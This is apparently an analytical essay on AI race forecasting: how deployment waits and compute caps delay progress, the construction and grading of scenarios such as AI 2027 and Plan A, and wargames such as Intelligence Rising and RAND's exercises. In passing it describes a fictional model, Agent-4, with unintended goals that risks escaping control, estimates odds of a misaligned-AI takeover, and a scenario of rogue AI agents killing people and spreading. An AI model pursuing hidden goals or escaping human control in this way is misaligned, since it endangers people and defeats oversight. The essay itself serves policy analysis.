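| Model in development | Research speed without a wait | Time needed without a wait | Time needed with waits | Total delay so far |
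|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Third | 4-fold | 3 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Fourth | 8-fold | 1.5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Fifth | 16-fold | 0.75 months | 1.25 months | 1.5 months |

Work on the third model, for example, starts with a month at the old twofold speed, which completes 2 of the 12 months of research. The other 10 take 2.5 months at fourfold speed. Each wait adds a delay shorter than the wait itself, but three waits together delay the fifth model by more than one waiting period.

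If AI instead improves in many small steps and each one has to wait, the total delay is roughly the length of the wait times the natural logarithm of the overall rise in research speed. An eightfold rise, as in the table, would mean a delay of about 2.1 waiting periods. In Gould and Bostock's model, which is much more complicated than this rule, a 60-day wait also delays superintelligence by 2.1 times its length, and a 14-day wait by 2.6 times. A longer wait slows progress more, so the newest model gains less of a lead over the permitted one for each day of waiting.

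The rule also helps to explain why the estimated delay is longer for a TED-AI than for a SAR. By the time a TED-AI is developed, more waits have passed and research has sped up further. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", and the comparison fits in one respect, because the wait delays progress most when the feedback loop between better AI and faster research is strongest. If better AI hardly speeds up research, the wait causes almost no delay.

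### Why delaying one training run does little

A delay to pretraining happens once, while the waits recur as AI gets better at research. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models during the pretraining delay and use anything it learns before January in the postponed run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research is continuing and will offset some, but by no means all, of the delay.

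By the rule for a single wait, losing two or three days out of 42 means that the missing model would have made research only about 5 to 8 percent faster than the models Anthropic has anyway. If it would have made research twice as fast, Anthropic would lose three weeks. Lifland's estimate therefore depends on how much of the next model's advantage Anthropic can get without a new pretraining run. Amodei's remark that research won't make up for everything doesn't contradict the estimate, because the next model could arrive weeks late while a milestone that depends on much later research is hardly delayed.

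annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids blocking training for a similar reason. Better methods would accumulate during the delay and take effect when training resumed, a build-up she calls an algorithmic overhang. She also thinks that blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing.

### Limits on computing power

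WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei would also set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying a model beyond them unless their safety and security had improved to match. Lifland thinks capping the computing power companies use for AI research is more promising. Such a cap can slow research continuously, whichever model the researchers use.

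In a version of the AI Futures Model adapted to treat training as one continuous run, a tenfold cut in research computing power slowed progress about sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applied equally to experiments, automated researchers and the training of new models.

Progress first slows tenfold, because the company adds to its training at a tenth of the previous rate. It doesn't lose its existing models, though, and its software keeps improving. Each unit of new training is therefore worth more over time, and progress partly recovers. Once it settles, the slowdown from a *k*-fold cut is approximately

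slowdown = *k*^((ζ + β)/(1 + β))

Here ζ and β mean the same as in Kwa's model. If software improvements get harder to find very quickly (a high β), a tenfold cut slows progress almost tenfold. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges (0.69 and 0.65), the slowdown is 6.5-fold, close to the simulated median.

If a company would need 12 months to reach a milestone, cutting its computing power tenfold would raise that to about six years, and halving it would raise it to about 21 months. The nine-month delay from halving is longer than the estimated delay from waiting 60 to 90 days before deployment. These comparisons assume that computing power would stay constant both after the cut and without it. Companies normally add computing power, so a lasting cap would delay them more than these figures show, but a company could reduce the delay by moving its remaining computing power to whichever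 use helps most. The estimate also depends heavily on the current rate of software progress, which is uncertain.

A government might instead let computing power grow, but more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled slower growth with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. F converts effective compute into a time horizon, and λ is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If C and E grow at the same rate and F is a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every 14 months.

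Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay using OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, an AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown starts. The delays are more informative than the dates because the 2029 baseline assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, and recent models have improved faster.

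To test the model, they compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the versions use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts, but the rise seemed to level off slightly for the largest versions. Accounting for this slowdown lengthened the estimated delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Data from two families is not enough to determine whether the original or the adjusted forecasting model is right.

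The main assumption is that experiments, not research labour, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. If computing power stayed constant, growth in the time horizon would gradually fall towards zero in Whitfill and colleagues' model. But progress could still speed up if AI gets much better at choosing experiments, as in the AI Futures Model.

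### Rivals, compliance and the use of the time

Lifland's figures for the two waits apply to a leading developer that obeys the rule throughout takeoff. The result could be very different if its rivals don't wait. Suppose the leader delays its SAR by two months, and a rival that was one month behind doesn't wait. The rival then has the world's first SAR, only one month later than the leader would have had it without the delay.

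Other developers had not matched Anthropic's wait when Amodei published his essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed in September that the frontier needs pacing. A few hours after the essay came out, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These limits could cap its final capability without slowing the research that leads to it. Amodei thinks only a law can get most developers to comply, but a law takes time to pass. If a SAR arrives in 2027, a rule that starts a year late may not delay it at all.

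Regulators would also have to decide which models the wait covers. If it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could improve its model in small steps that each fall below the threshold. The proposal by annawang compares each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small steps count together toward the threshold. To start the wait, the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the developer can use that version only for safety testing, though it may continue training the model. She suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, since some flaws in more capable models take longer to find.

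A hash proves which version the developer filed and when, but not that nobody used the model early. Amodei's rule is also harder to check because it bars a new model from capabilities research but not from safety research, and one project can serve both purposes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly thinks an unwilling company could easily game Amodei's proposed risk assessments.

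The estimates also measure time gained, which a company can waste. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Lifland's estimate of two or three days doesn't include any lead that this security work preserves. The estimates also assume a fixed wait, but it could last longer than planned if testers find a serious flaw.

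### Is the delay substantial or too short?

In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei calls the extra time "very substantial in a race" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of major Chinese developers. With a six-week delay, Anthropic could lose half of a three-month lead over an American rival, which is more than the third of its lead that Kokotajlo's audience typically expected a company to sacrifice.

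Critics compare the delay with the time they think is needed for safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days at most, assuming no progress happens during them. By the rule above, they would gain only 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

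Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a company that releases a model late may lose customers and much of its lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. But Amodei has also argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed wait would gain much less than that.

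If the delay stayed at 2.1 times the wait, a wait of about six months would gain a year. The wait would probably need to be longer, since the ratio falls as waits get longer. The AI Futures Project has briefly discussed a rule that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research. At the same ratio, that would gain up to 19 months, which is within Amodei's range but far short of the many years that Lifland thinks are needed. A company that adopted the rule when its rivals did not would also do its research with models older than its typical lead over them.

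## Written scenarios and how they are built

Scenario writers take events in order and ask at each point what every actor would do next. They use this method to try to work out what the leader, its rival and their governments would do with the days gained by a deployment delay. A growth model can estimate the number of days, but not what the actors would do with them. The writers' answers depend on what they assume about untested capabilities.

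Three recent projects built their scenarios in different ways. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, by starting from a best guess and working forwards one period at a time. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* by combining the answers to nine yes-or-no questions. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, sets out a policy called Plan A. The project assumed that one government had good judgement and worked out how everyone else would respond.

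### AI 2027: writing forwards

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until the story reached an ending. The team then scrapped that draft and started again. Many of the numbers came from trend models, and the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the actors in a simulated crisis, and on comments from over 100 people. They weren't aiming for a particular ending. After finishing the first ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

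In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. It fully automates coding in early 2027 and could have superintelligence by the end of that year. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain then finds signs that Agent-4, a model that makes the company's research 50 times as fast, may have goals its developers didn't intend. The story then branches depending on whether the company keeps using Agent-4.

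The most important untested capability in the scenario is the research speed-up. AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 and 50 times as fast less than a year later, far beyond anything anyone has measured. The writers also had to settle on one possibility for Agent-4's goals, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. They had Agent-4 value for their own sake things that most agents would want only as a means to something else. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland recalls that they gave this choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

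### The Centre for Future Generations: combining yes-or-no answers

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, worked from August 2024 to April 2025. By their account, they first listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept the nine that depended least on one another. They dropped public backlash, for example, because it acts mainly by affecting other parameters, and job losses because those follow from what AI can do. The nine include whether AI can automate AI research, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether a binding international safety agreement exists.

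Nine yes-or-no parameters have 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Applying the four exclusions they published as examples leaves 210 combinations. Narrowing these to about ten storylines took much more judgement, mainly about which differences would matter to policymakers.

The five published scenarios are a plateau, dominance by big AI companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a takeoff, each with two endings. They are arranged along two axes, whether automated research drives rapid progress or progress plateaus, and whether one actor or several dominate development. The axes help readers compare the scenarios but didn't generate them, since two axes with two options each would give four scenarios.

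One of the nine answers covers the untested capability. It is "yes" if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast, even if nobody deploys them for it. This usefully separates having a capability from using it, but threefold and fiftyfold speed-ups both count as "yes". A two-month lead would equal six months of progress at the old pace with a threefold speed-up and 100 months with a fiftyfold one.

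The researchers removed every combination in which the United States and China escalate their rivalry without automated AI research, since they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a high enough priority. This exclusion matters especially for forecasting a race, because governments act on what they believe, as they did in the missile race of the 1950s. The set omits the possibility that two governments race just as hard towards an AI capability that never arrives.

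Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, reviewed the drafts. In the first version of the arms race scenario, competition always led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested it could instead settle into a long standoff, so the researchers wrote both endings. They considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the reviewers, and the researchers used AI 2027's projections as a ceiling for computing power. Any agreement between the two projects is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

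### Plan A: fixing one side's choices

Plan A is a scenario written as a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the story's rule is for the United States to make only good choices while everyone else follows their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart the United States.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the agreement. In 2029 the United States proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. The owners of large data centres declare their AI chips, each country inspects the other's facilities, and new training stops. Within a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its computing power. Research resumes in the open in 2030 and pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field.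 A careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

The plan relies on guesses about several untested capabilities. The writers assume that, without an agreement, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030. They also assume that within a year or two engineers can build devices to monitor data centres. They calculate that a secret project using 1.5 percent of a country's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

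The approximate rule for a lasting cut in computing power gives a similar answer for the secret project. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, research on 1.5 percent of the chips would be about 30 times slower, so five months of work would take over 12 years. But the rule doesn't account for the research a secret project could copy, and Plan A requires almost all AI research to be public.

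The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how writing a scenario changed the plan in it. The writers wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that much of the technology for verifying the pause would not exist by then. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

Plan A also comes with sketches of the alternatives. The success estimates in the table are Lifland's and assume that a government attempts the plan starting in early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact numbers. The last column shows the range across five of the writers.

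| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's projects | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

If these estimates are right, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would add about half a point to the chance of avoiding a takeover, so an unlikely plan can be worth promoting. Whether promoting it is the best use of anyone's effort depends on how much the effort would change the odds, which the table doesn't show.

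### The conjunction problem

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

Steps in a race are seldom independent. A government that has merged its AI companies into one project is more likely to guard that project heavily, so adding heavy security to the scenario lowers its probability only a little. A detail with no such connection to the earlier steps, such as an AI's exact goals, lowers it much more. If the first of ten steps has an 80 percent chance, and each later step has a 95 percent chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 50 percent chance.

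People often judge a story more likely when it includes more events. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first, yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the second and 0.14 percent for the first. An invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

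In another of their experiments, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. Of these students, 85 percent said "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" was more probable than "bank teller".

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that scenario exercises can distort experts' judgement too. In experiments described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts estimated the probabilities of a country's possible futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada, before and after working through detailed scenarios. Imagining how each future could come about made it seem more likely. They ended up giving mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. The effect was larger among experts who draw on many different ideas, although they usually forecast better than those with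 one big theory.

When scenarios are published without probabilities, readers can assign them probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. For example, someone who reads all ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations and finds each about 20 percent likely has assigned a total of 200 percent. One remedy is to have readers divide 100 points among the endings and "something else".

The same problem can make a story's dates too early. A comment on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) argues that a writer who always picks the most likely next step will reach the end too soon. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking six months and a 40 percent chance of taking 18. A writer who picks the most likely time for each step gets a two-year story. But the four steps take 3.6 years on average, and the chance that every step takes six months is only 13 percent.

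The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It warns that writing a scenario can create false confidence and make the writers attach too much importance to one future. It also notes that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, since saying that something happens "with 38% probability" would read oddly. Its main defence is that a scenario can test whether a plan makes sense without being probable as a whole. The project compares this to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm before awarding it a contract, even though a good blueprint alone wouldn't be enough to win it.

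One of the project's examples concerns legal liability for AI developers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain could keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose the lead to DeepCent. Liability law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it would do little to resolve this dilemma. The argument depends only on a choice like this being possible. Someone more worried about criminals misusing AI could write a scenario in which liability helps a great deal. People would then have to argue about which scenario is more plausible, which again requires probabilities.

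### How earlier scenarios fared

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He tried to describe each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. The later evaluation *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
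| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

As expected, the share of correct predictions falls the further ahead they look, though each year has too few predictions for the figures to be precise. Astral Codex Ten lists chip export controls, the board game Diplomacy and AI propaganda among the misses. How impressive the 54 percent score is depends on how surprising the predictions were in 2021. The evaluation can't fully establish that, because it has no comparison group of forecasters who answered the same questions that year.

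Several people have graded AI 2027's predictions. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on track. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

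The result depended heavily on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging categories gave 58 to 66 percent, but averaging individual predictions gave 75 percent, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The time horizon for coding was growing at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a central run of the timeline model published with the scenario, but at 66 percent of the pace shown in the graph that the team had shared, which contained an error.

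If events move at a fraction *p* of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places *m* months after publication should happen after *m*/*p* months. AI 2027 places coding automation about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after about 32 months, in December 2027. At 75 percent, it would arrive in August 2027. This assumes a constant pace, but the graders expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay automation further.

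When Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026, they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. The rise is only partly a sign of faster progress, because they had also removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. A writer of AI 2027 told Second Thoughts that AI company valuations, graded at 44 percent a few months earlier, had since roughly caught up.

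For a race forecast, the more serious errors are about the competitors. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other companies, while the graders thought the actual American leader was at most two months ahead in early 2026. A leader that close to its rivals has much less time to spend on safety. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives computing power top priority in mid-2026. As of August, Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. They considered the predicted six-month gap between Chinese and American models basically right. The scenario's largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI.

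Other assessments have rated AI 2027 more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that progress was only about a month behind the scenario, though its author noted that the first predictions were the easiest to verify. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, which is 51 percent of the total but 87 percent of the 31 with a clear status. Dangerous abilities tended to arrive earlier than predicted. For example, a model with hacking skills like Claude Mythos Preview's doesn't appear in the scenario until early 2027. Most predictions about general capability were running late.

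FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on the original timeline forecast, also found close parallels in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In both the scenario and reality, a model learned to hack as a side effect of learning to code, and its developer kept it from the public. FutureSearch is less convincing when it compares the sidelining of safety-minded staff in the story with the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which a judge blocked. A long story offers many details to match, and nobody decided in advance what would count as a match. FutureSearch acknowledges that it couldn't measure how many details were right. It moved its own forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

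### When a scenario changes the race

People in the race read these scenarios. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's policy team about a year after *What 2026 Looks Like* came out. AI 2027 had millions of readers, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* names US Vice President JD Vance as one of them. This creates reflexivity, where a forecast alters the events it describes.

In the race-or-pause game from earlier, the same scenario could push a president toward racing or toward pausing. After reading a scenario in which China races to the end, an American president might put the chance that China will pause at 45 percent instead of 55. If the president thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good, racing then becomes the better choice. But if the president comes away believing it would be 20 times as bad, 45 percent is more than enough to justify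 a pause. The net effect depends on which part of the story readers believe, and nobody has measured that for AI 2027.

Scenarios are also harder to grade because they can influence the events they predict. If a warning persuades a government to change course, graders will count the prediction as a miss even though the warning worked, and if a company copies the story, they will count it as a hit even though the writers helped to cause the outcome. The clearest evidence of this influence would come from asking officials and executives what they expect before and after they read a scenario, preferably with a comparison group that reads something else.

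Kokotajlo's team wants to influence events. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he hopes to inspire many other people to write scenarios. Having more scenarios to choose from could keep readers from treating any one as inevitable. After releasing Plan A, the team also published proposals for regulation, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

### The objections to Plan A

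Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Plan A wins China over by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. China's leaders might also understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

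Friedman's objection shows a gap in the writers' method but doesn't refute their forecast, since they are open about the odds of adoption. They assume from the start that America acts wisely, so they don't test how Congress, the courts and the AI companies would respond, and any of these could stop the plan. The scenario also leaves out a possibility that a reader of the project's announcement raised: a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous might take over the companies.

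Friedman also cites the writers' own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6 percent a year, which gives the agreement a two-thirds chance of lasting from 2029 to the pause in 2035 and slightly less than an even chance of lasting until 2040. Astral Codex Ten explains that the writers rejected a much longer slowdown partly because arms-control agreements tend to fall apart, so the safety research has to finish before the agreement collapses.

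Verification is another weak point because much of the technology for it doesn't exist. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment found core work not started or behind schedule. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 reports that the writers replied that slow progress on verification would make Plan A riskier and more expensive, but still the best response. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and limited inspections. These would be easier to agree on, but might come too late if AI automates its own research by 2030.

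In comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method, which others copy before the American regulator finishes investigating. He would rather destroy chip factories and their machinery, which governments can find and count. One of the writers replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much larger advantage in a world with few other chips. Another writer, Romeo Dean, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because requiring companies to publish their methods won't discourage research enough.

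Hamamoto says the economic projections have drawn the most criticism. Even with the slowdown, real GDP grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 percent a year. The writers answer that the figures come from their own economic model and are uncertain. They are confident only that AI will transform the economy and give governments enormous sums to distribute.

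In the scenario, fees on computing power and robots fund payments to each American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The writers call this a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair. The American payment grows from about 38 times the foreign average to 111 times, even though the agreement needs most of the world to take part. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make the chips or the machines used to produce them, to bargain hard over their share.

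## Role-played exercises with human and AI players

A scenario writer decides what every actor does, but in a role-played exercise different people play the companies and governments, so a plan can fail because another player has a reason to stop it. The facilitator still has to decide, or the rules specify, how fast AI improves and whether an attack succeeds, and in an AI race nobody has been able to test either.

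### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, grew out of role-play exercises at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. Four teams usually play: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours. Most games have 8 to 12 players, and each turn covers two years.

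Suppose Alphabet is slightly ahead of Tencent. The teams start the turn by negotiating. The American government may ask Alphabet to join a public-private partnership, while the Chinese government and Tencent plan their moves together. Each team then chooses any two policy actions it can think of and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep any of these choices secret. All four teams commit before they learn the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out the results together. If China secretly uses an action to steal Alphabet's research, Alphabet may not find out until much later.

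The facilitator keeps track of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power (roughly its influence, military strength and hacking ability). Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how the game settles the main questions:

| Event | What decides it |
|---|---|
| A new AI capability | Earlier advances and the research capacity assigned to it. The facilitator can also announce an independent discovery |
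| A cyberattack | The two sides' cyber power and dice |
| Nationalising an American company | Extra checks for opposition from Congress or the courts |
| A US election, every two turns | Dice, adjusted for things like unrest and the economy |
| Compliance with a treaty | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will cheat |
| Whether the final AI is safe | Dice, with some room for the facilitator's judgement |

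New capabilities come from a technology tree, a chart of AI advances in which each one requires earlier ones. The highest of its four levels is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of the game in which a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it gave to a project.

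A small change to a rule like this can move the arrival of advanced AI by years, even if the players make the same choices. Suppose a team rolls four dice each turn and needs at least one six to climb a level. It has a 52 percent chance each turn, so climbing four levels takes an average of 7.7 turns, or more than 15 years. If a five also counts as a success, the average falls to about five turns, or ten years.

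The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly to show players that progress could surprise them and partly to keep world politics recognisable until the end of the game. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than they had expected. The pace was a good guess, but the games provide no evidence for it because the designers set it before anyone played.

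Other rules also influence how the players behave. Governments get only two policy actions every two years, so they will struggle to keep up with AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Their finding that government policy is usually slow and reactive is therefore partly a result of the game's rules.

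### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. The findings come from a structured elicitation of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. Each independently listed recurring patterns, then a colleague who had not run any of the games led a session where the three grouped their answers. The facilitators had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games. The paper mostly gives frequencies in words such as "often" and "usually", which a forecaster can't convert into probabilities.

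Companies in the games spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then put it off until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

If these had been 40 independent tests of real companies, they would suggest that the chance of a delay is below about 7 percent. But the players had nothing real to lose, and teams often reached this point on the final turn, when a delay could no longer help them. Anthropic has since postponed a training run and held back a model for months, though it has not faced the game's final choice. Some teams did pause before anyone had built radically transformative AI, and their games tended to end better.

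More than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, so the usual result was several winners instead of one. The length of the turns helps explain this. If two companies each have a 52 percent chance of success per turn, they tie in 35 percent of the turns in which at least one succeeds. If each has an 80 percent chance, they tie in 67 percent of those turns. Two companies that tie in the game could be almost two years apart in reality, far longer than the leads companies now argue about. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

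Teams also formed blocs by nation. The Chinese government and its company often acted as a single team without anyone telling them to, while American companies cooperated with their government but were more likely to deceive it. These blocs are fairly realistic, but four teams can form two pairs in only three ways, and the two pairings that don't follow nationality would put at least one company in an alliance against its own government.

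Stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. In the later turns, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a single theft could erase a lead a team had spent the whole game building. When theft didn't work, the losing side sometimes attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In about a third of the most recent games, China used military force to take over Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI progress in the West but did not stop it.

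Most cooperation was top-down, through nationalisation in China and public-private partnerships in the United States. Players agreed to slow down or jointly develop radically transformative AI in only a few games, and in those, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. The facilitators saw the best outcomes when players began building trust early and backed a treaty with strong verification. Even then, the final result usually depended on a dice roll.

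At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI races. Such players know more about the subject than most people, but they may also act out the races they have read about. Most players were from Europe or North America, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese actors. The facilitators report that, in the games, China was at least as careful about safety as the United States and usually more predictable. This shows how mostly Western players imagine China, which may be quite different from how its government would behave.

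### RAND's crisis games

In RAND's Infinite Potential games, players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend how the government should respond. They then receive an update in which things have usually got worse. Players don't compete to build AI, and dice rolls don't determine when it arrives. A typical game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who often play the senior officials advising the US president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

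*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six games that used the scenario closest to an AI race. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support. The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

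Their advice depended on what they feared most. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about the technology were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The race-or-pause game leads to the same pattern.

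In another scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials. Before they learned who was responsible, the players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. They thought the United States should prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had launched the attack, but would need China's help to contain an AI that had acted alone. A government could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first few days could do serious harm.

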